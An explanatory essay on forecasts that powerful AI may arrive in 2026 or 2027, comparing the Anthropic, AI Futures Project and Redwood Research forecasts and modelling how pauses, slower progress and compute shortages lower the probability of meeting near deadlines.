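# How delays affect forecasts of powerful AI by 2026 or 2027, and how to model their probability

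## What the 2026 and 2027 forecasts say, and what counts as a delay

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Since late 2024, a few of the people who build the most capable systems and a few professional forecasters have named 2026 or 2027 as the time when AI might match or beat top human experts at most work done on a computer. A shortage of chips, a failed research idea or an order to stop training could each delay progress by half a year, which matters much more to a forecast of next spring than to a forecast of 2045. How much a delay matters also depends on what the forecasters committed to. The best-known forecasts differ in wording and subject, and one of them is conditional.

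### The dates from Anthropic

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In October 2024 he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about the good that "powerful AI" might do. He wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but that it could also take much longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* treated the second point as an admission that he had no clear timeline.

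The company's wording soon became firmer. On 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) told the White House, which had asked for advice on an AI action plan, that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In a news post about the submission, Anthropic wrote, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The post's range ends in early 2027 instead of at the end of that year. The post credits this forecast to Amodei's essay, but the essay contains no such sentence.

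The AI safety group Redwood Research compared these wordings in autumn 2025. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, it took "we expect" to mean a probability above 50% and "could" to suggest something more like 25%. It took the submission's flat statement that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration" to mean perhaps 80% before January 2029. The large difference between 25% and 50% matters when scoring the forecast. If Anthropic meant 25%, it thought all along that powerful AI would probably not exist by the middle of 2027.

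In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026 (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026), Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away", though possibly "considerably further out". He saw a "decent chance" of it arriving within one to two years and a "very strong chance" within the next few, but gave no numerical probabilities. Counted from publication, one to two years runs from January 2027 to January 2028, so his earliest date was about twelve months later than in his first essay, published fifteen months before.

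At Davos, Amodei also made a narrower forecast, which covered only software engineering. According to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), he projected that the industry was six to 12 months from AI doing most of that work from start to finish. That window ends in about January 2027.

### The AI 2027 scenario and the forecast of November 2026

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after he left the AI company OpenAI. On 3 April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how the next few years might go. In the story, AI coding agents speed up AI research until AI passes human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. A co-author's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, is subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

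The group lengthened its estimates over the following months and then shortened them again. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They gave a 35–65% chance that a broader kind of system, TED-AI, would arrive before 2028. The biggest influence on them was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. Eli Lifland had previously put his median for SAR at about 2030, according to a comment of his that Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reprinted in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Mowshowitz thinks the group has shortened its estimates somewhat too much and puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not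 so far under".

"Likely in 2027" summarizes methods whose results differ by more than a year. Lifland and colleagues' full model, filtered to match METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. A simple extrapolation of "research taste", the skill of picking good research ideas, gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating the speedup that AI company staff report from using AI gave mid-2028.

The condition in brackets limits this forecast to the case where governments and companies do not deliberately slow development. If they do slow it in 2027 and SAR arrives in 2028, that would not show the forecast to be wrong. Anyone who wants the unconditional probability of SAR in 2027 has to account for the chance of a slowdown separately. The Anthropic statements have no such condition.

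### What the milestones are

Amodei's 2024 definition of powerful AI describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. It can use every interface available to a person working remotely. It can carry out tasks that take hours, days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification as a good employee would. It has no body but can operate laboratory equipment and robots through a computer. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summarizes this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The list in Anthropic's 2025 submission keeps that phrase but leaves out the copies and the speed, and requires abilities "matching or exceeding" those of Nobel winners. A system with these abilities that is too expensive to run in millions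 of copies could therefore meet the 2025 definition but not the 2024 one.

The AI Futures Project prefers milestones tied to a choice a company would make. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, define the Automated Coder (AC) as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. SAR is the equivalent point for research, at which the company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. TED-AI (Top-Expert-Dominating AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. Redwood Research places powerful AI above SAR and a little below a system that could do any remote job better than people.

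Suppose a company has a SAR in October 2027, and its successor meets Amodei's full definition of powerful AI in March 2028. Lifland and colleagues' SAR forecast would be on time. Anthropic's news post would be wrong. Redwood Research would call its prediction clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously could not automate AI research, remote scientific work or most remote office jobs, and powerful AI would arrive eight months after that. Amodei's January 2026 forecast of "1–2 years" would miss by about two months, while his "next few years" would hold. His October 2024 phrase "as early as 2026" gives only the near end of a range, so no later arrival date could contradict it. Most of the difference between these results comes from the forecasts' definitions.

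All of these milestones concern what a system can do when its developer uses it. AC and SAR do so by definition. TED-AI *could* automate white-collar work, whether or not any employer has let it. Redwood Research points out that Anthropic's prediction does not require a public release either, since a company might keep such a system to itself for a while, though Redwood expects strong public evidence to follow soon. The Davos forecast is less clear, because "handling most software engineering" might mean either an ability or what software firms actually do. Effects on the economy come later. In his 2024 essay, Amodei expected the great gains in medicine and against poverty within five to ten years *after* powerful AI, as The Decoder reported. Little change in ordinary offices by 2028 would therefore be evidence about adoption, but only weak evidence about whether these forecasts were late.

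### Most likely year, median and mean

A careful forecaster uses a probability distribution rather than a single date, dividing 100 percentage points among the years and giving more to those that seem more likely. The numbers below are invented, but their shape is typical of AI timelines, with a peak in the near future and a long, thin tail of later dates.

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
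|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 22% | 27% |
| 2028 | 18% | 45% |
| 2029 | 13% | 58% |
| 2030 | 10% | 68% |
| 2031–2035 | 17% | 85% |
| 2036–2045 | 10% | 95% |
| 2046–2055 | 5% | 100% |

The mode is the single most likely year, here 2027. The median is the date by which the cumulative probability reaches 50%, here some time in 2029. The mean is the average of all the dates, weighted by their probability, and it falls in 2031 because a few very late dates make it later. If the last 5% of the probability moved fifty years later, the mean would move two and a half years later, but the mode and median would not change. If there is any chance that the milestone never arrives, the mean does not exist, which is one reason forecasters usually quote medians. Someone with these beliefs can, without contradiction, call 2027 the most likely year and give a 73% chance that the milestone comes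 after it.

Some newspapers compared the modal year in *AI 2027* with its forecasters' later medians, which made the forecasts appear to have slipped further than they had. In November 2025, AI Futures Project added a note to the scenario, reprinted in the newsletter *AI Forecasting*, explaining that 2027 was the group's modal year at publication and that its medians were "somewhat longer". In early 2026 the group wrote *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* to complain that the Guardian, the Independent and other papers had compared the old mode with new medians. The piece gives the April 2025 medians for AGI (artificial general intelligence, which the group equates with TED-AI) as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median was December 2030, which is about two and a half years later than his earlier median but about three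 and a half years later than the 2027 mode. The mistake is easy to make, and in his case it adds about a year to the apparent delay.

A writer who builds a scenario by choosing the most probable next event at each step, and the most probable time it will take, also tends to reach the end too early. Suppose a project has four independent research steps, done one after another. Each most probably takes three months but averages six, because some take much longer (a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 3 months). The most probable durations add up to 12 months, nine months less than the most probable total of 21 months. The median total is about 23 months.

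### Delay against a baseline

A delay is how much later a milestone arrives than a forecaster predicted. The number means little unless you know which milestone and forecaster it refers to, when the forecast was made, and which statistic was used, such as the median. If TED-AI arrives in mid-2029, it will be two years later than AI passes human level in the *AI 2027* story, about one year later than Kokotajlo's April 2025 median, and two years earlier than Lifland's. Even a good forecaster should see milestones arrive later than their median half the time, so a delay relative to a median isn't a sign of a bad forecast.

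The cause of the lateness matters as much as its size, because different causes affect later dates differently. Let *D* be the number of months the remaining progress would take at the expected rate.

- A one-off delay of *p* months, such as a pause in training, moves arrival to *D* + *p*. Afterwards progress resumes at the old rate.
- A rate slowdown, in which progress falls to a fraction *f* of the expected rate and stays there, moves arrival to *D*/*f*.
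- The target may turn out to lie further away than anyone thought, by *x* months of work. Arrival moves to *D* + *x*, though nothing in the laboratories has slowed.

If powerful AI is forecast to be 12 months away, a three-month pause, progress at 80% of the expected rate, or a target three months further off would each extend the wait to 15 months. If it is forecast to be 48 months away, the pause would still add three months, but the slower progress would add twelve.

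The AI Futures Project found a rate slowdown when it graded its own scenario in February 2026. According to Observer, the group estimated that progress was about two-thirds as fast as it had expected. If that pace had continued, each remaining year of the scenario would have taken about eighteen months.

Errors about the distance are harder to see, and they can make a forecast too early or too late. For AC, the group had long relied on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought AC would need, at 80% success, from three years to one. He also estimated that models' horizons were doubling every four months. Dividing the requirement by three saves about 1.6 doublings, so on a steady trend this change alone brought AC more than six months closer. An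 error of the same size in the other direction would add six months. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubted whether any finite time horizon corresponds to AC. Redwood Research gives a reason to expect forecasts to be too early, which is that full automation needs a long tail of skills that most medium-length tasks never use and that may be especially hard to train.

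In principle, each cause of delay affects the measured trend differently. During a pause the trend goes flat, and afterwards it climbs at its old slope. In a slowdown the slope drops. If the milestone was further off than it looked, the trend stays on schedule but the milestone isn't reached by the forecast date.

### Where things stood in early December 2026

At the start of December, no developer had announced a system that meets all of Amodei's definition, and the forecasters still wrote of SAR and TED-AI as being in the future. AI had met parts of the definition, but very unevenly. Amodei's first requirement includes both proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels. On 26 November, in *AI #196*, Zvi credited Claude and a human collaborator, Levent Alpoge, with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Anthropic had since used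 Claude to shorten the machine-checkable version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. In the same issue, Zvi called AI "remarkably bad" at writing.

AC is difficult to judge from outside because it depends on what a company would rather give up. In January 2026 the head of Anthropic's coding tool said that AI generates "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, Observer reported. That is far from showing that the engineers are dispensable. In autumn 2025, when AI probably already wrote most of Anthropic's committed code, its staff estimated that Claude made them only 20–40% faster, according to Redwood Research.

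AI had begun to automate AI research, but only partly. In October, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin spoke of "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI). According to *2027*, by The Random Archivist, he was describing researchers and models working together. In November, OpenAI classed its new model Astra 6.2 as "High" in AI self-improvement. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research, and the trend reached SAR in late 2027, then about a year away.

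The strongest evidence that the target may be further away than it looks came on 22 November, in Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam compared benchmark trends with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and found that the tasks it completes in real work are far shorter than the benchmarks suggest. At an 80% success rate, the length of real tasks inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than either the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's chart would imply. His argument uses little or no data from Anthropic, whose acceleration had led the forecasters to revise their views two weeks earlier, so it does not directly address that acceleration.

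Few of the forecast deadlines have passed. The year 2026 will end within weeks, but that won't refute forecasts that powerful AI could arrive "as early as" 2026. Redwood Research interprets Anthropic's "early 2027" as lasting until the end of April on a stricter reading and the end of June on a more charitable one, which leaves five to seven months.

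## Why the same delay matters more to a near date

A six-month pause starting now would use up nearly all the time left before Anthropic's "early 2027" forecast window ends. Simple arithmetic gives the amount by which a delay lowers the probability of powerful AI by a given date, but the calculation is different for an interruption than for a lasting slowdown.

### A one-off delay

Let *D* be a deadline in months from today, and let F(*D*) be the baseline probability that the milestone arrives by then. Suppose a one-off delay of *d* months is certain and starts now. The milestone then arrives in time only if it would otherwise have arrived at least *d* months before the deadline, so the probability falls from F(*D*) to F(*D* − *d*).

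We can quantify this with a lognormal baseline, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. The wait is then as likely to be more than twice the median as less than half of it. If *m* is the median and *σ* is the standard deviation of the logarithm, then F(*D*) = Φ(ln(*D*/*m*)/*σ*), where Φ gives the share of the standard normal distribution below a point.

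In an illustrative case, not taken from any forecaster, the median is 9 months, *σ* is 0.6 and the deadline is 13 months away. ln(13/9)/0.6 is 0.61, which gives a 73% chance of arrival in time. A six-month delay leaves seven useful months, so ln(7/9)/0.6 is −0.42 and the chance drops to 34%. If the median and deadline are instead 9 and 13 years, the chance without a delay is still 73%, because the ratio of deadline to median is the same, but a six-month delay lowers it only to 71%.

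| Delay | Median 9 months, deadline 13 months | Median 9 years, deadline 13 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% |
| 1 month | 68% | 73% |
| 3 months | 57% | 72% |
| 6 months | 34% | 71% |
| 12 months | under 0.1% | 68% |

A delay of *d* months lowers a forecast by the baseline probability that powerful AI arrives in the last *d* months before the deadline. A six-month delay therefore lowers the near forecast by 39 percentage points and the distant one by about two. A one-month delay lowers the near forecast as much as a one-year delay lowers the distant one.

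The effect of a delay depends on its size relative to the spread of the forecast. The middle half of the near forecast runs from about 6 to 13.5 months, and the middle half of the distant one from about 6 to 13.5 *years*. If someone were sure that powerful AI would arrive in the second half of 2039, a six-month delay would ruin that forecast too. But nobody claims to know a distant date so precisely, so in practice the same delay affects near forecasts more.

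The effect of a delay also depends on where the deadline falls relative to the median. With the same nine-month median and a deadline three years away, the six-month delay lowers the probability from 99% to 98%. A lognormal with a median of 33 months gives only a 6% chance of arrival within 13 months, and the same delay cuts that to about 0.5%, a loss of less than six percentage points but more than nine-tenths of the original probability.

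The formula assumes that the interruption starts immediately. If a six-month pause starts in month nine, the milestone has already arrived in half of all cases, so the probability of reaching it by the deadline falls to 50% instead of 34%. A near deadline also leaves less time for an interruption to start. If an interruption has a 2% chance of starting in any given month, the chance that at least one starts is 23% over 13 months and 96% over 13 years. A given kind of interruption is therefore less likely to happen before a near date, but it lowers the probability of meeting that date far more if it does.

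### A slower rate of progress

For a lasting slowdown, the time needed is the number of doublings left multiplied by the doubling time. The doublings are usually measured in METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates it. METR has more than a hundred software tasks, and it times skilled people, whom it pays, on most of them. It runs each AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the time people need. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%.

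A model with a two-hour horizon may always succeed at some two-hour tasks and always fail at others. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. In January 2026 it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found that recent doubling times were 131 days when measured from an earlier starting year and 89 days from a later one (METR 2026). *METR Time Horizons*, a post written in response, predicts that the pace will return to seven months in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) uses a sizeable share of computing budgets and companies can no longer expand it so fast. Doubling times of four months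 and seven months are therefore both reasonable assumptions for the next two years.

On 8 May 2026, METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it had tested in March. It also noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If the horizon was 16 hours in mid-March 2026, reaching one working month (167 hours) would take log₂(167/16), or about 3.4 doublings. Reaching one working year (about 2,000 hours) would take about seven.

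| Target at 50% success | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 10 months (January 2027) | 13.5 months (end of April 2027) | 24 months (March 2028) |
| One working year | 20 months (November 2027) | 28 months (July 2028) | 49 months (April 2030) |

AI would be able to complete tasks that take a person a working month by the end of 2027 if the length of tasks it can handle doubles every four months, but not if it doubles every seven. The slowest doubling time that meets this date is about 6.4 months, so the forecast could still be correct after a considerable slowdown. For tasks that take a working year, the slowest is about 3.1 months, which leaves almost no room for a slowdown.

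Slowing from a four-month to a seven-month doubling time makes every wait 1.75 times as long. This adds about 10 months to the wait for the working month and 21 to the wait for the working year. In the lognormal example, it lowers both the near and the distant forecast from 73% to 37%. A near date is therefore no more sensitive than a distant one to a slowdown that starts today, although it is more sensitive to interruptions.

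A slowdown that starts later delays near targets less. If horizons double every four months until the end of 2026 and every seven months after that, they reach a working month only three months later than they would have at the faster rate, and a working year about 14 months later, in September 2029.

The historical data do not settle which rate to use. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) repeatedly fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results on four measures of AI ability and tested them on later results. Three measures, including METR's horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best description was two straight lines, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so Epoch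 AI could not determine a growth rate. The fourth measure, on which models get five attempts to write working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration.

The starting point is uncertain too. If the true horizon in March was 32 hours, every date in the table moves forward by one doubling. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's newest evaluations on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks far longer than those in the old set, and some abilities are still growing exponentially.

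### An uncertain target

Defining success as a working year instead of a working month adds 3.6 doublings, or 14 months if each doubling takes four months and 25 months if each takes seven. That choice alone shifts the forecast more than most pauses would.

The success rate is another such choice. In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI*, Ryan Greenblatt put the 80% horizon of the best public models at a bit over an hour. Reaching a working month at 80% success would take about seven doublings from there, as many as it takes to reach a working year at 50% success. For the Automated Coder, Kokotajlo and colleagues had in mind a working year at 80% success, which is harder than either.

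The kind of task matters just as much. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, and each factor of ten is another 3.3 doublings. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), Greenblatt estimated that the 50% horizon was about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks for software that is easy to check and needs few new ideas. He had expected it to be four times longer. By his estimate, AI had already passed the working-month target on such software by 1 March 2026. On randomly chosen engineering tasks inside AI companies, he thought the horizon was two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, which is a lag of one to one and a half doublings, or four to six months at the faster rate.

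There may be no useful number yet for work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

A model that reaches the chosen horizon may still be far from automating AI research. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt wrote that fully automating research engineering would probably still take a while after AI could do month-long tasks at 80% reliability. He guessed that automating the rest of AI research would then take three months to a year and a half.

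People have also overestimated how far AI must advance to reach a milestone. *METR Time Horizons* guessed that AI companies would speed up their own research about twofold once models had horizons of about six months, which it expected in early 2028. METR's November study found that progress at Anthropic was already nearly twice as fast as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

### Greenblatt's test of "early 2027"

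In November 2025, in an analysis for Redwood Research, Greenblatt tried to make Anthropic's date testable before it arrived. He spelled out what powerful AI would have to automate, then looked for forecasts of what should happen along the way if Anthropic was right. Anthropic had provided few. Amodei had forecast the share of code that AI would write, but Greenblatt thought that was a poor guide to how useful the AI was. He therefore made his own intermediate forecasts by working backwards from a system that finishes training at the start of March 2027, assuming fairly smooth progress instead of one enormous breakthrough.

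He took the relative spacing of milestones from the *AI 2027* scenario, in which he judged that powerful AI appears in September 2027. In October 2025, he thought the real world was about where the scenario had been in June 2025, 27 months before powerful AI appears. Anthropic's date was 17 months away. The remaining milestones therefore had to fit into about 60% of the scenario's time, and the gap between a superhuman coder and powerful AI shrank from six months to three and a half.

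| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Most engineering tasks that take a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Most tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Most tasks that take many months, and 90% of those that take a few weeks |
| December 2026 | Not listed here | All or virtually all research engineering |
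| February 2027 | Not listed here | All or virtually all AI research and development |
| March 2027 | Not listed here | Everything in the definition of powerful AI |

The tasks in the table are a random sample of the company's real engineering work. The times are for a capable engineer who has the right skills but doesn't know the project. A fivefold speed-up means AI is worth as much to the company as having all its research engineers work five times faster.

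Greenblatt gave powerful AI by early 2027 a probability of about 6%. His main reason was that the length of tasks AI could complete would have to grow from one working day to ten between March and June, which is 3.3 doublings in three months. METR's trend at the time pointed to AI completing tasks of only 16 hours with 50% reliability by the end of 2026, and tasks of three hours with 80% reliability. He also thought the timeline left far too little time between automated engineering and powerful AI. Making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%, and this last stage could take one to four years.

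He considered several ways progress might beat the trend. AI could speed up AI research early, companies could learn to scale up reinforcement learning properly, horizons could start to grow faster than exponentially, or someone could make a huge algorithmic breakthrough. He thought each was unlikely in the time available, and that breakthroughs of the necessary size happened roughly once a decade. He had more sympathy for the objection that the trend was too young to trust very far, since AI could barely do software engineering on its own eighteen months earlier. Partly for that reason, he gave a 15% chance that engineers would become more than ten times faster by the end of 2026.

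The March requirement seems to have been met roughly on time. Greenblatt estimated performance on internal tasks by halving METR's horizon, which was 16 hours, and half of that is one working day. The best public evidence for the speed-up is from the following quarter, when Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this increase that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

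After March the evidence is mixed. METR surveyed Anthropic's staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). People using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken at face value, these answers suggest the September speed-up is on schedule. But they come from informal polls and interviews, and the measured rate of progress had risen only 1.9-fold. Outsiders can't easily check further, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

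No public evidence shows AI completing most two-week tasks drawn at random from a company's work, let alone most of those that take many months. Naam's figures from inside OpenAI suggest much shorter horizons, though they are for 80% success and come from a different company. The task-length part of the June requirement therefore looks unmet in December.

AI had not taken over research engineering by October either. METR found that people were still in control and mostly used AI as an assistant. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprinted, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarized METR's conclusion: AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The December deadline is still a few weeks away, but METR found AI in a supporting role only two months before it.

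AI partly met one requirement early. By about October or November 2026, it was supposed to be able to build huge, easily checked programs from scratch, such as a new version of the compiler for the Rust programming language. By March, Redwood Research could already cite a C compiler that Claude had written almost entirely by itself. Greenblatt's AI agents had also done what looked like three to 12 months of useful work on each of two large software projects, although the code was low quality.

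Anthropic's timeline has slipped, but Greenblatt's forecast was too slow. He had expected December 2026 to match the table's entry for March 2026, with engineers about 1.75 times faster and AI doing nearly day-long tasks. METR's 16-hour horizon came about nine months ahead of the trend he was extrapolating. Zvi adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

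Greenblatt had said beforehand that if the result fell between the two paths, he would shorten his own timelines and Anthropic should lengthen its. By March 2026 he had raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%.

### When many things have to go right

A common argument against near dates is that too many things have to go right. If a date depends on five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of succeeding on schedule, the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the date is unlikely even though each step is likely.

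The last part of Greenblatt's timeline is a chain of this kind. AI has to automate engineering before it can automate all of AI research, and the timeline relies on that automated research to reach powerful AI in March. The whole stretch is only three and a half months long, so a two-month delay at the start would be hard to make up later. A forecaster who allows three years for the same steps could lose two months on one step and make them up on another.

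Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the steps are independent. If the five steps in the example always succeeded or failed together, the chance of all five would be 80%. In AI, the steps are probably strongly correlated, since whatever made engineering easy to automate may help with research too. Greenblatt thinks that early arrival and fast later progress are correlated. In Redwood Research's 2026 forecasts, his median for TED-AI is about 3.5 years later than his median for "AI R&D parity", the point at which a company would rather fire everyone working on AI research than go back to the AI of 2020. But if parity comes before 2035, he expects the wait between the two to be only about 1.75 years. Part of the difference comes from the long tails of both distributions, and part from this correlation.

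The argument fails where one route can replace another. If three independent routes each have a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 66%. Multiplying the three chances gives under 3%, which is the chance that all of them work. Progress needed only one of the routes on Greenblatt's list to beat the trend. If the four routes were independent and each had a 5% chance, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of at least one would be 19%, so rejecting them one at a time makes the whole list look weaker than it is. Progress beat the old trend in 2026, and more than one of the routes seems to have contributed. Horizons on easily checked software grew faster than exponentially, on Greenblatt's reading, and AI sped up AI research.

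This argument can also lead a forecaster to count the same setbacks twice. METR's trend comes from years in which ideas failed and hardware arrived late, so extending it already allows for about the usual amount of delay. Someone who extends the trend and then adds more delay for those same setbacks will get a date that is too late. Only setbacks that are new, or worse than before, justify adding more. Forecasters can't always tell whether the trend already includes an obstacle. Greenblatt, for example, could not say whether the last, hardest skills needed for full automation were already part of it.

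## Delays from compute, chips, power and money

METR's trend comes from years in which AI companies' computing power grew several-fold annually. If that growth slows, extending the trend gives dates that are too early. A 2027 date depends heavily on how long chips, data centres and power plants take to build, because companies must start most of these projects at least a year ahead.

### What companies use compute for

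Compute is processing power, which AI companies buy as specialised chips or rent from cloud providers. They use it to train new models, run experiments, and run finished models for customers (inference).

A final training run needs a large cluster of chips for months. If the cluster opens three months late, the company can wait or train a smaller model, so the result is close to a one-off delay. Researchers also need compute for experiments that show which ideas work. With too little, they test fewer ideas each month, and progress slows for as long as the shortage lasts. A shortage of inference compute affects research less directly. The company has to turn customers away, which leaves less money for next year's chips, and its own AI research agents get less time to run. An inference shortage could also postpone powerful AI under Amodei's 2024 definition, which requires millions of copies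 of the model.

Customers and research compete for the same compute. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Amodei said that a company decides how much compute to buy long before it knows how many customers it will have. In his simplified example, a company pays $100 billion a year for compute and plans to use half for customers and half for research. If more customers come than expected, profits rise and research gets less compute. Strong sales can therefore slow research, at least until new chips arrive. Amodei thinks the loss is modest at the margin, because each extra dollar of research compute adds less than the one before.

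Compute was scarce for much of 2026. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that even record spending was not buying enough to meet demand. By May, the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). More efficient software and hardware have eased the shortage somewhat. In November, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimated that capacity for running AI agents was growing by a factor of 4.6 a year, while raw computing capacity was growing by a factor of 2.6.

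### How slower compute growth would slow the time horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculated how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay growth in METR's time horizon. They started by observing that both the horizon and the compute used for research and development (R&D) grew at steady exponential rates between 2019 and 2025. R&D compute here includes training and experiments but not inference.

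Their model has two parts. In the first, the time horizon *Y* depends only on "effective compute", which is training compute *C* multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, *A*. Twice as efficient an algorithm is worth as much as twice as many chips. If 1% more effective compute lengthens the horizon by *γ*%, then:

growth of *Y* = *γ* × (growth of *C* + growth of *A*)

In the second part, better algorithms come from experiments, and ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If experimental compute stayed constant, *A* would grow more and more slowly. In the long run, *A* grows at *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of experimental compute, where *λ* is the benefit of more experiments and *β* is how quickly ideas get harder to find.

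If training and experiments keep the same shares of R&D compute, both grow at the same rate *g*, and the two parts combine into:

growth of *Y* = *γ*(1 + *λ*/*β*) × *g*

The horizon's growth rate is therefore proportional to compute's growth rate, so if compute grows half as fast, the horizon takes twice as long to double. Whitfill and colleagues estimate *γ* at about 0.45 and use 0.95 for *λ*/*β* at OpenAI, which makes the whole multiplier roughly 0.89. Ten times as much compute would then make the horizon nearly eight times as long.

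The result holds only if *γ* stays constant as models grow. To test this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share the same algorithms. A single slope explained 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, or 95% after a correction for models trained on too little data for their size. The largest models still fell somewhat below the fitted line, and the test covered only two families.

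To make the forecast, the researchers estimated OpenAI's past and future compute. For 2018 to 2025, they estimated its R&D spending from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, then converted the dollars into compute by guessing which chips OpenAI used and how fully it used them. For the years to 2030, they used OpenAI's spending forecasts, which The Information reported in September 2025, and assumed that chips would keep getting cheaper at the past rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at about its historical pace until roughly 2028 and then slows.

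In the model, the slowdown delays AI that can do week-long tasks at 50% success by about two years. It delays month-long tasks at 50% success from 2029 to 2033, and at 80% success by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the work remains when the slowdown begins. For example, if growth fell to a third of its old rate at the start of 2028, a milestone due in 2027 would arrive on time, one due in early 2029 would arrive two years late, and one due in early 2030 would arrive four years late.

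These dates are based on METR's old seven-month doubling time. If horizons instead doubled every four months, they would reach a working month around April 2027, before this slowdown begins, so the slowdown would not delay that milestone. They would reach a working year in July 2028 without the slowdown, and about 13 months later if growth fell to a third of its earlier rate.

The delays depend much more on some assumptions than on others. If OpenAI kept hiring at its usual pace while its compute growth halved, the horizon's growth would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. But the delay to week-long tasks grows from two years to seven if each extra unit of compute adds less than the one before, and there is weak evidence of this from the largest Llama and Qwen models.

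### Progress from software alone

Whitfill and colleagues exclude a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster on the same hardware. In their main model, millions of excellent AI researchers would make no difference without more compute for experiments. They write that the model is accurate only while compute is the bottleneck.

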